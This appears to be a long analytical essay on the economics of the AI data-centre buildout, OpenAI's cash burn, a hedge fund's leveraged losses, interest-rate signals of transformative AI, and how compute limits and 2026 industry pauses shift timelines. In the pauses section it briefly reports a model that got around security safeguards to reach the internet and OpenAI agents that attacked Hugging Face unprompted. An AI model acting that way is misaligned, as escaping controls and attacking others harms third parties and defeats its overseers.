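If ten gigawatts of new data centres had no customers for a year, their owners would miss the $110 billion of revenue that JPMorgan thinks they need. They would save some of their running costs, especially electricity. But they would still have to pay for $400 billion of capital, and the chips would be a year closer to obsolescence. The table adds up these costs, assuming that capital costs 8% a year and the buildings and power equipment last 20 years.

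| Life of the chips | Revenue needed per gigawatt each year | Lost chip value, ten gigawatts | Cost of capital and ageing buildings | Cost of one idle year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $14 billion | $75 billion | $41 billion | About $115 billion |
| 5 years | $11 billion | $45 billion | $41 billion | About $86 billion |
| 6 years | $10.3 billion | $37 billion | $41 billion | About $78 billion |

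The share of the project funded by debt determines how much of this loss the lenders bear. If the chips last five years and debt funds three-quarters of the project, the owners put in $100 billion and lose about $78 billion of it, not counting the return they hoped to earn. With 95% debt, the owners would put in only $20 billion, and the lenders would bear most of an $84 billion loss unless later revenue made up for it.

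Leaving all 129 gigawatts idle for a year would cost about $1.1 trillion, more than JPMorgan expects the large cloud companies to earn from their operations in 2027. This is very unlikely, since customers already use much of the existing capacity. A more realistic danger is that demand grows too slowly to fill the newest sites. If the average data centre sold 50% of its capacity instead of 71%, at the same price, it would earn about $7.7 billion per gigawatt, a shortfall of $3.3 billion.

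### OpenAI's plan to 2030

OpenAI's plans assume that the company will spend more than it earns for years. The Financial Times saw a company presentation with forecasts for 2026 to 2030, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the totals:

| 2026 to 2030 | Total |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $840 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $856 billion |
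| Other spending | $262 billion |
| Cash shortfall | $278 billion |

Compute alone would cost OpenAI slightly more than its total revenue. The company expects its yearly revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, so most of the money would arrive near the end of that period. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 but is on course to spend it all by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

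If OpenAI's revenue growth came a year late and its spending didn't change, its shortfall would more than double, from $278 billion to $592 billion. This assumes that 2027 brings in the same $36 billion as 2026, and that each later year brings in what OpenAI had forecast for the year before, for total revenue of $526 billion. OpenAI could spend somewhat less on compute because it would serve fewer customers, but only where its contracts allowed it to buy less.

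This would also affect other companies, because Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data-centre business base much of their expected revenue on contracts with OpenAI, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026). Some signs suggest that OpenAI is ahead of its plan. Its forecast shortfall was $305 billion in May, and by October it was telling investors that annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

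### A fund founded on the forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner has staked more on superintelligence arriving early than almost any other investor. After publishing *Situational Awareness* in 2024, he started a hedge fund of the same name with a few hundred million dollars. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Goldman (2026) reports in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that Aschenbrenner put in almost all of his own money.

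The fund bought shares in companies that would supply the buildout, including chipmakers, power producers and former Bitcoin miners with large electricity connections. It also bought a stake in Anthropic. To offset some of the risk, it shorted companies that AI might harm. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and loses money if the price rises.

For two years this worked well. The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and had gained 1,551% since it began, according to Financial Express' *439% returns made him an AI investing star* (2026). By then it had over $20 billion of investors' money and had borrowed to enlarge its positions to as much as $45 billion.

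AI shares fell sharply in July. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that investors had become worried about the cost of the buildout and higher interest rates (*Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*). The fund had entered the month with $1.60 of shares and $1 of short positions for every dollar of its own, according to Mint. Its holdings in the memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia fell by 55–65%, while some software and outsourcing companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. The short positions, which were meant to protect the fund, therefore mostly added to its losses, although a bet against Micron, another memory maker, made money.

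A simple example reproduces the size of the loss. A fund with $100 of its own owns $160 of shares and is short $100 of others. The shares it owns fall by 35%, which costs it $56, and the shares it is short rise by 11%, which costs it $11. It has $33 left. Its positions now total $215, so they have grown from 2.6 times its own money to 6.5 times without any new trades. At that point its banks ask for more cash as security, in what traders call a margin call, and the fund has to sell. (This may be why Financial Express gives the fund's leverage as about four times, since the ratio would have passed that level on the way up.)

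On 29 July the investment firm Citadel approached the fund and within a day had bought most of its $16 billion public portfolio at a 10% discount. Over the next five trading days CoreWeave rose 47%, SanDisk 33% and SK Hynix 19%, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Citadel profited because it could hold the shares until prices recovered.

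Situational Awareness lost 67% in July and 65% over the whole third quarter. An investment of $100 in January had grown to $539 by the end of June, then fell to about $189 by the end of September, which was still a gain of 88.5% since January. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had only $35 left and would need a gain of 186% to recover.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

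An investor who borrows can lose everything even if she is right about where prices will end up. If a share halves and then triples, it ends 50% higher. An investor who bought $100 of it with her own money finishes with $150. If she had also borrowed $100 and bought twice as much, her shares would have been worth $100 at the low point, exactly what she owed, and the lender would have sold them, leaving her with nothing.

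Short positions have the same problem. An investor who shorts a software company, expecting AI to ruin it eventually, can go broke if its shares double first. Elon Musk said he agreed with Aschenbrenner about what superintelligence could do, but added that the timing of investment decisions "matters immensely".

A data centre financed with 95% debt costs 20 times what its owner put in, which is far more leverage than the fund had. The owner is safer in one respect, because its lenders don't revalue the site every day and demand cash when the price falls. But it has to make loan payments every year, so a tenant that fails in 2028 could ruin it even if demand for AI is enormous in 2030.

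### The November letter

Aschenbrenner defended his forecast in a letter to investors of more than 160 pages, dated 24 November 2026. He predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026). Mint reports that he expects AI to make three years of progress during 2027, Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research by November of that year, and Anthropic and OpenAI together to bring in more than $1 trillion of revenue. In the reported excerpts, he allows for a regulatory ban but doesn't give a probability for 2028, whereas the AI Futures Project at least gave a range.

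According to the letter, superintelligence will ruin many investors who never bet against it. More than 400 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500 index could become almost worthless, and bonds, property and gold would lose much of their value. Aschenbrenner thinks Nvidia may sell more chips over the next few years than Wall Street expects, but that AI will then learn to design chips and software good enough to replace Nvidia's. If he is right, the arrival of superintelligence on time would cause losses for some of the companies and bondholders now paying for the buildout.

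Critics mostly attacked the economics. Adam Majmudar, an engineer at OpenAI, said the letter is wrong about what lets companies charge high prices, and the investor Gavin Baker pointed out that its thesis holds only if the leading AI companies keep their advantage over competitors. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in being believed, because his fund owns Anthropic shares, which he calls "shockingly cheap". The fund's model puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $420 billion to $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, depending on how tight the constraints are. Analysts expected revenue of $130 billion for the whole of that year. An annualized figure isn't directly comparable with a full-year total, but the higher scenario would still require far more growth than analysts expect.

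Aschenbrenner accepted responsibility for the July loss, though he argued that it should have been nearer 50%. The fund has since stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and begun looking for a chief risk officer. But in September it bought about $315 million of options that pay out only if certain shares rise a long way. Options magnify gains as borrowing does, but the buyer can lose only what was paid for them. If the rise comes late, the fund's banks can no longer force it to sell, but the fund will lose the whole $315 million if the options expire first.

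### Whether the buildout is a bubble

AI shares came under pressure again in the autumn. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimate to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 6.4%, and some buyers began to suggest a value of $1.1 trillion. Khaleej Times attributes the pressure on chip and cloud companies to high valuations, the cost of the buildout and Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia.

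METR published its report on Anthropic on the day the Nasdaq fell. The two events may have been unrelated. AI shares can fall while the evidence for early superintelligence is getting stronger, because share prices also depend on interest rates, competition and how much good news they already reflect. Plenty of investors still wanted to buy at the $1.5 trillion flotation two weeks later, though we can't tell from that whether they were right.

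People who see a bubble often make Zuckerberg's comparison with railways and fibre. In 2002 only 7% of the fibre-optic network was in use, and demand took years to catch up. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the present buildout is different because demand for compute exceeds supply. This is a good reply for the data centres that are open now, but a weaker one for those due in 2028 or 2029, whose customers don't yet exist.

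The comparison with railways and fibre may also be too favourable to data centres. Tracks and fibre can sit nearly unused for years and still be valuable to whoever buys them from a bankrupt owner. If demand for a new gigawatt of data-centre capacity came five years late, the building and power connection would still be useful, but the $22.4 billion of chips would have reached the end of the life JPMorgan assumes for them. Over half of the investment would be lost, and the new owner would have to buy chips again.

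In a survey of 155 family offices, which manage the money of very rich families, three-quarters expected the AI bubble to burst within five years, but almost none planned to reduce their exposure, according to Spear's. Staying invested can make sense for a family with no debts and decades to wait. Others may be hoping to sell before everyone else does.

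## How much of the spending superintelligence forecasts explain

Companies may be building data centres because they expect superintelligence, or because customers want more AI than existing data centres can supply. These explanations are hard to separate, partly because strong sales also lead forecasters to predict earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues use AI companies' revenue as one of three ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. If spending rises while forecast dates move earlier, growing sales could have caused both.

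### Customers who are already waiting

By autumn 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year and OpenAI's at about $50 billion. Both companies would probably have sold more with more chips. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in the spring, but demand was growing faster. Some AI companies were switching from flat monthly fees to charging by usage.

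The main reason was the spread of agents. A programmer running several at once can use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and companies usually charge per token. The programmer's employer is paying for work it wants done now, and doesn't need a view on superintelligence.

Sanjay Mookim, who heads JPMorgan's research on Indian shares, told NDTV Profit that at present token prices a new data centre would pay for itself in three years on a conservative estimate and two with luck. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $40 billion, a payback of two and a half years means earning $16 billion a year after running costs. An investor who believed this would build even without a forecast of superintelligence.

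However, the estimate assumes earnings stay level. If they fell by a third each year, payback would take about four and a half years, nearly all of the five-year life JPMorgan assumes for the chips. If they halved each year, the data centre would earn only $32 billion in total, however long it ran. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster than that, but earnings per gigawatt needn't fall as fast, because better software gets more work out of each chip and customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models.

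Mookim's figure also applies only to building an additional data centre. If every company builds because of today's prices, the extra supply may lower them. He accepted that it was a "genuine question" whether demand was big enough to reward everyone investing, though he still expected AI capital expenditure to grow by 60–70% in 2027.

### Contracts that rest on someone else's forecast

Cloud companies can point to signed contracts as well as current sales. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimated how much the five largest American builders would spend in 2027, before any of them had published a figure. The table gives the paper's numbers, in billions of dollars, and the main evidence for each 2027 estimate. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

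| Company | 2024 | 2026, forecast | Growth since 2024 | 2027, estimate | Evidence for the 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 200 | 2.4 times | 285 | OpenAI's commitment to 2 GW of Amazon's chips and Anthropic's to 5 GW |
| Alphabet (Google) | 53 | 180 | 3.4 times | 255 | Contracts to supply several gigawatts of its own chips |
| Microsoft | 44 | 175 | 4.0 times | 250 | Leases on data centres that have yet to open |
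| Meta | 39 | 135 | 3.5 times | 195 | Its stated intention to keep increasing investment |
| Oracle | 7 | 65 | 9.3 times | 105 | Higher revenue guidance and a $50 billion financing programme |

These contracts are weaker evidence of present demand than they look. Much of Amazon's contracted demand comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which expect to pay out of revenue they don't have yet, so that demand depends on their forecasts. Microsoft's commitments on leases that haven't started yet grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Microsoft owes those payments to landlords, so they are evidence of the demand it expects rather than of commitments from customers.

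Of the five companies, Meta is the most likely to be spending because of a forecast. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate for Meta on its plans to keep investing alongside its Superintelligence Labs, not on outside customers. Zuckerberg has told investors that he is building early in case superintelligence comes soon.

### Whether believers spend more

Meta's spending growth since 2024 has been the third-fastest of the five companies, but it should have been unusually fast if belief in early superintelligence were the main cause of the buildout. Microsoft's spending grew faster, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has justified building on quite different grounds. In an interview quoted in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, he said that everyone was going to race for energy and compute and that "there will be overbuild".

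AI companies' spending doesn't simply follow their leaders' timelines either. Amodei's timeline is short, yet Anthropic ordered compute more cautiously than OpenAI. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted twice as much future capacity as Anthropic by the first half of 2026.

The comparison is small, and executives may not say in public what they believe. It also understates the influence of people who expect superintelligence soon, who can raise other companies' spending by buying from them or competing with them. Oracle, for example, had the fastest growth in spending and is building for OpenAI. But the comparison counts against the idea that when a chief executive expects superintelligence largely determines how much the company spends.

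Wachter and Wachter also calculate how much AI would have to improve to justify the spending projected up to 2027. If companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, as the calculation assumes, then productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. This would add about 5 percentage points in total to American economic growth by 2030, which is far more than the most cautious economists expect but well short of an intelligence explosion. The calculation can't show whether companies are overbuilding, because it assumes they have judged their prospects correctly. But it shows that someone could consistently defend this level of spending while expecting superintelligence much later.

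### What interest rates should show

Financial markets offer a separate test of what investors expect. Suppose someone lends money for a year instead of spending it now. The interest has to make up for her impatience, ρ. It also has to make up for the fact that she will be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to her. If her consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γg, where γ measures how much she wants to smooth her consumption over time. Lending is just worthwhile when the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

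r = ρ + γg

If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. A 5% chance of extinction each year would add about 5 percentage points.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using real interest rates to forecast transformative AI. They define this as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. They prefer interest rates to share prices, which are hard to interpret because faster growth might raise them while extinction would make shares worthless. In data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, and survey data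 from 89 countries gave similar results.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post in early 2023, when real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen, and on 31 March 2026 the American 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin still considered this within the normal range and far below what a market expecting 30% growth would produce. He added that heavy borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up, which is a separate effect from savers expecting to be rich.

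The test is good at detecting investors' confidence in explosive growth or extinction, but it can easily miss a modest probability. A 30-year bond pays a fixed sum at the end, which would be worth almost nothing to its owner in either case. A 10% chance of such an outcome therefore lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate over 30 years. The table applies the formula, assuming investors expect a 3% rate in normal times and see some chance of 30% growth from 2029 onwards.

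| Chance of 30% growth from 2029 | 10-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Certain | 25.4% | 29.1% |

A 30-year rate of 2.75% is therefore hard to reconcile with investors seeing about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2029. It is compatible with a 10% chance, especially since nobody knows exactly what the rate would be without AI. If AI had raised the 30-year rate by one percentage point, the implied chance of explosive growth or extinction would be about 26%.

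Many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by roughly a percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tested whether AI was responsible by adding up the changes in four such estimates during three-day windows around AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows, so AI news does not explain the rise. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of it, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. A Reuters columnist, however, has suggested that long-term bond markets may at last be adjusting to the larger AI spending plans.

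Superintelligence could also arrive without 30% growth if customers adopted it slowly, and interest rates might stay moderate even if growth sped up. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced a cure for ageing, people might save more now to afford it. Uncertainty encourages saving too. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI boom raises expected long-term growth to about 7% a year but raises the safe interest rate by only half a point, because the future also becomes much riskier.

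### Bond yields around new models

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that bond yields fall when companies release major AI models. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such models. Yields on some long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the simple formula, yields should have risen if the releases raised growth expectations.

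To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates and adjusted for having tested many different bonds. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates gave a result as extreme about 4% of the time. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance. Another test, which shifts the bond data in time instead of choosing random dates, gave weaker evidence, with figures of 8% and 15%.

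They then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, but showed no significant change around the 13 where it moved later. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI, though with so few releases, other news could still have affected the result. The windows also overlap, especially in 2025, and yields began to fall 10 to 15 days before the releases. Leaks could explain the early falls, since outside testers often see a model before the public does.

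Taken literally, the formula implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the perceived chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Over 30 releases the fall in expected growth would add up to nearly 1.5 points, a strange response to good news about AI. Economists have proposed several other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the buyers of safe bonds expect to become poorer. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had published a different model in which expecting transformative AI pushes rates up.
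- AI may enrich people who save much of what they gain, which increases the demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth may make the American government's debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more, because tax revenue rises with growth much faster than spending does. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against an American default.

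Bond investors seem to pay attention to AI, but their reaction is compatible with expecting either faster or slower growth. They also don't decide how many chips to order. Zuckerberg can spend Meta's money on the assumption that superintelligence will arrive early, even if none of the investors who buy Meta's bonds expect that, because they only need to believe that Meta will repay them.

### A rough division of the money

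The $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027 can be divided by what has to happen for each part to pay off. In 2022 the five companies spent $155 billion, including on warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and they would presumably spend about that much without an AI boom. The other $935 billion would buy roughly 23 gigawatts of data centre capacity at $40 billion per gigawatt. On JPMorgan's figures, customers would have to spend about $22 billion a year per gigawatt, or $514 billion a year in total, for that investment to break even.

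OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers now spend about $117 billion a year. Nobody has measured how much more they would buy today if they could. If they wanted 25% more, the extra spending would pay for about 6% of the new capacity. If they wanted twice as much, it would pay for about 23%. Adding the ordinary $155 billion gives the range in the first row.

| What the spending needs in order to pay | Share of 2027 spending |
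|---|---|
| Present demand, including customers who are waiting | 20–35% |
| Strong continued growth in demand | 50–80% |
| Something close to superintelligence | 0–15% |

The top of the last range counts the whole $156 billion increase in Meta's yearly spending since 2024 as a bet on superintelligence. The bottom assumes that Meta could earn the money back from advertising. The estimate for present demand could be too high, because data centres built in 2026 will already serve some of the waiting customers, or too low, because it includes unmet demand only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

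The largest uncertainty is how capable AI must become to produce the growth in the middle row. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers had to pay for all the new capacity, their spending would have to grow more than fivefold, to about $630 billion a year. That would take about two and a half years if spending doubled every year, and Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than that. If better coding assistants and office software can sustain such growth, the table is roughly right. But if customers will spend that much only on AI that can replace most experts, the middle row belongs with the last one, and two-thirds or more of the spending depends on something close to superintelligence.

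The shares also concern what would make the spending pay off, which can differ from why a company spent the money. Meta might build a data centre because Zuckerberg expects superintelligence, then recover the cost by selling advertisements. The forecast would have caused the spending, but the spending would pay off even if the forecast were wrong.

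## How compute limits and deliberate pauses move the date

Forecasters who expect superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 mostly assume that AI companies will keep adding compute at roughly the recent rate. The buildout therefore affects the date that some of its investors are trying to meet. The date moves later if chips, money or electricity run short, or if companies and governments deliberately slow down.

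Suppose a milestone needs a model trained with a hundred times as much compute as today's best. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log 100 / log g

This gives 2.9 years at fivefold growth and 6.6 years at twofold growth.

### Why fivefold growth is hard to sustain

The compute used to train the leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The world's stock of AI chips grows more slowly, perhaps threefold in a good year, so a company can keep up fivefold growth only by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If its compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew threefold, it would need roughly all the world's AI chips by the end of 2029.

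If compute kept growing fivefold a year, money and power would run short at about the same time. Assuming each year's chips do 1.35 times as much work per dollar and per watt as the last year's, spending and electricity use would have to grow 3.7-fold every year. Anthropic's compute bill, about $39 billion a year in autumn 2026, would reach $2 trillion three years later, about 2% of the world economy. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would become nearly 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, more than twice the capacity of all the AI data centres in the world in 2026.

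This is one reason many timelines put much of their probability before about 2030 and spread the rest over decades. A forecaster might think a milestone will take between one and 100 million times today's compute, with each factor of ten equally likely. The table shows her dates as of the end of 2026, ignoring better algorithms.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Growth stays fivefold | Growth drops to twofold after 2030 |
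|---|---|---|
| 25% | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 50% | September 2032 | End of 2034 |
| 90% | Spring 2037 | August 2045 |

She gives each year until 2030 a chance of about 9%, and each year after the slowdown about 4%. The slowdown delays her median by a little over two years but her 90% date by more than eight. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for an automated coder is even more lopsided, presumably partly because compute growth also slows in later years in his model.

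### Estimating the delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to calculate how much slower compute growth would delay the trend in METR's time horizons. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and so on both training compute and algorithms. Finding better algorithms requires experiments, and because ideas get harder to find, the algorithms keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. Slower growth in compute therefore slows both parts of effective compute, and

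growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. (These are exponential rates, so half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold growth.)

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as the forecasting model requires. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the team estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they don't consider the evidence decisive.

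They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, the date the simple trend gives. It reaches the same horizon at 80% success seven years later than the trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% success is delayed by seven years instead of two.

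The estimates start from a seven-month doubling time for horizons, which have grown faster than that since 2024, so the dates are probably too late. The lengths of the delays also depend on a projection that OpenAI may have changed since. But the estimates still show that a slowdown beginning in 2028 can do little to prevent a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. The slowdown matters much more if AI misses that milestone in 2027, because the remaining progress would then take longer than the old trend suggests.

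### If better algorithms make up the difference

Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that research progress depends only on compute for experiments, so adding AI researchers doesn't speed it up. This excludes the feedback loop that the fastest forecasts rely on. In a version that also counts human researchers, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version still has no AI doing the research.

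Forecasters who expect the loop to take off think AI will find better algorithms quickly enough to make up for a shortage of chips. From METR's data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. The table starts from fivefold compute growth and a horizon that doubles every seven months, then cuts compute growth to twofold under different assumptions about algorithms.

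| Compute growth a year | Gain from algorithms a year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| 2 times | 1.7 times, because research slows with compute | 16 months |
| 2 times | 3.5 times, as before | 10 months |
| 2 times | 12 times, because AI doubles the pace of research | 6 months |

If AI could double the pace of algorithmic research without more chips, progress would be slightly faster than before the slowdown. METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, about the level of the best models in 2026.

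Earlier in 2026, it seemed that the acceleration might have been a single jump, Claude Mythos, caused by an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute, as Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR found in November that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This counts against Todd's suggestion and shows that progress can speed up without training compute growing any faster, but it doesn't show that progress would have continued if training compute had stopped growing.

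If Tadepalli is right that growth in the compute used for experiments explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, AI is unlikely to double the pace of research without more chips, and the last row of the table is probably too optimistic. He concludes that his result supports regulation that restricts compute for research and development.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

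That same month Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, though not to halt training. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei thought proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He now believed that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

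The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang disagreed with it. Huang was then running a company that sells most of the chips. Trump's opposition is probably the greater obstacle because, according to Amodei, some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call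 for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

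Outsiders can't easily check that Anthropic is doing any of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October but still released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

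### From days to years

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how far these measures would move its forecast dates.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for "dangerous capabilities" in general | |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
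| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A six-week delay can have such a small effect because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods on small models, which the postponed run can use when it starts. Amodei accepts that this research will make up for some of the lost time, but not nearly all of it. Lifland also suspects the forecasting model slightly underestimates the resulting delay. A waiting period has more effect because it delays every new model, at a time when each would otherwise be speeding up work on the next.

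StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He could be right even if Lifland's estimate is correct, since six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still hardly change when somebody builds superintelligence. But by Lifland's estimates, even the 60–90-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The rest would have to come from the other provisions of his proposed law, which include a more general requirement to pace development.

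The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. It thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States couldn't slow down for long enough alone. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

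thezvi also thinks Amodei's measures are inadequate. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its competitors to copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company which races to superintelligence in order to set this example also gives its competitors a reason to race.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that data centres would keep opening in the meantime, leaving companies with unused capacity, often called a compute overhang. Suppose companies stop training larger models for two years while their compute grows threefold a year. When the pause ends, they can train a model with nine times as much compute as the last one. If they have also kept improving their algorithms 3.5-fold a year, effective compute jumps by a factor of about 110. Testers would have had no chance to find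 problems that first appear in models of intermediate size, because companies would not have built any.

Supporters of a pause can answer that the jump only takes companies to about where they would have been anyway, and that safety researchers have gained two years. This is a good answer about the date, but a weaker one about how fast AI would then progress. Suppose that without a pause an SAR would arrive in mid-2027 and need a year to develop superintelligence. After a two-year pause it would arrive in mid-2029, and with several times as many chips it might need only six months. Superintelligence would come 18 months later, but people would have half as long to react once AI had taken over the research.

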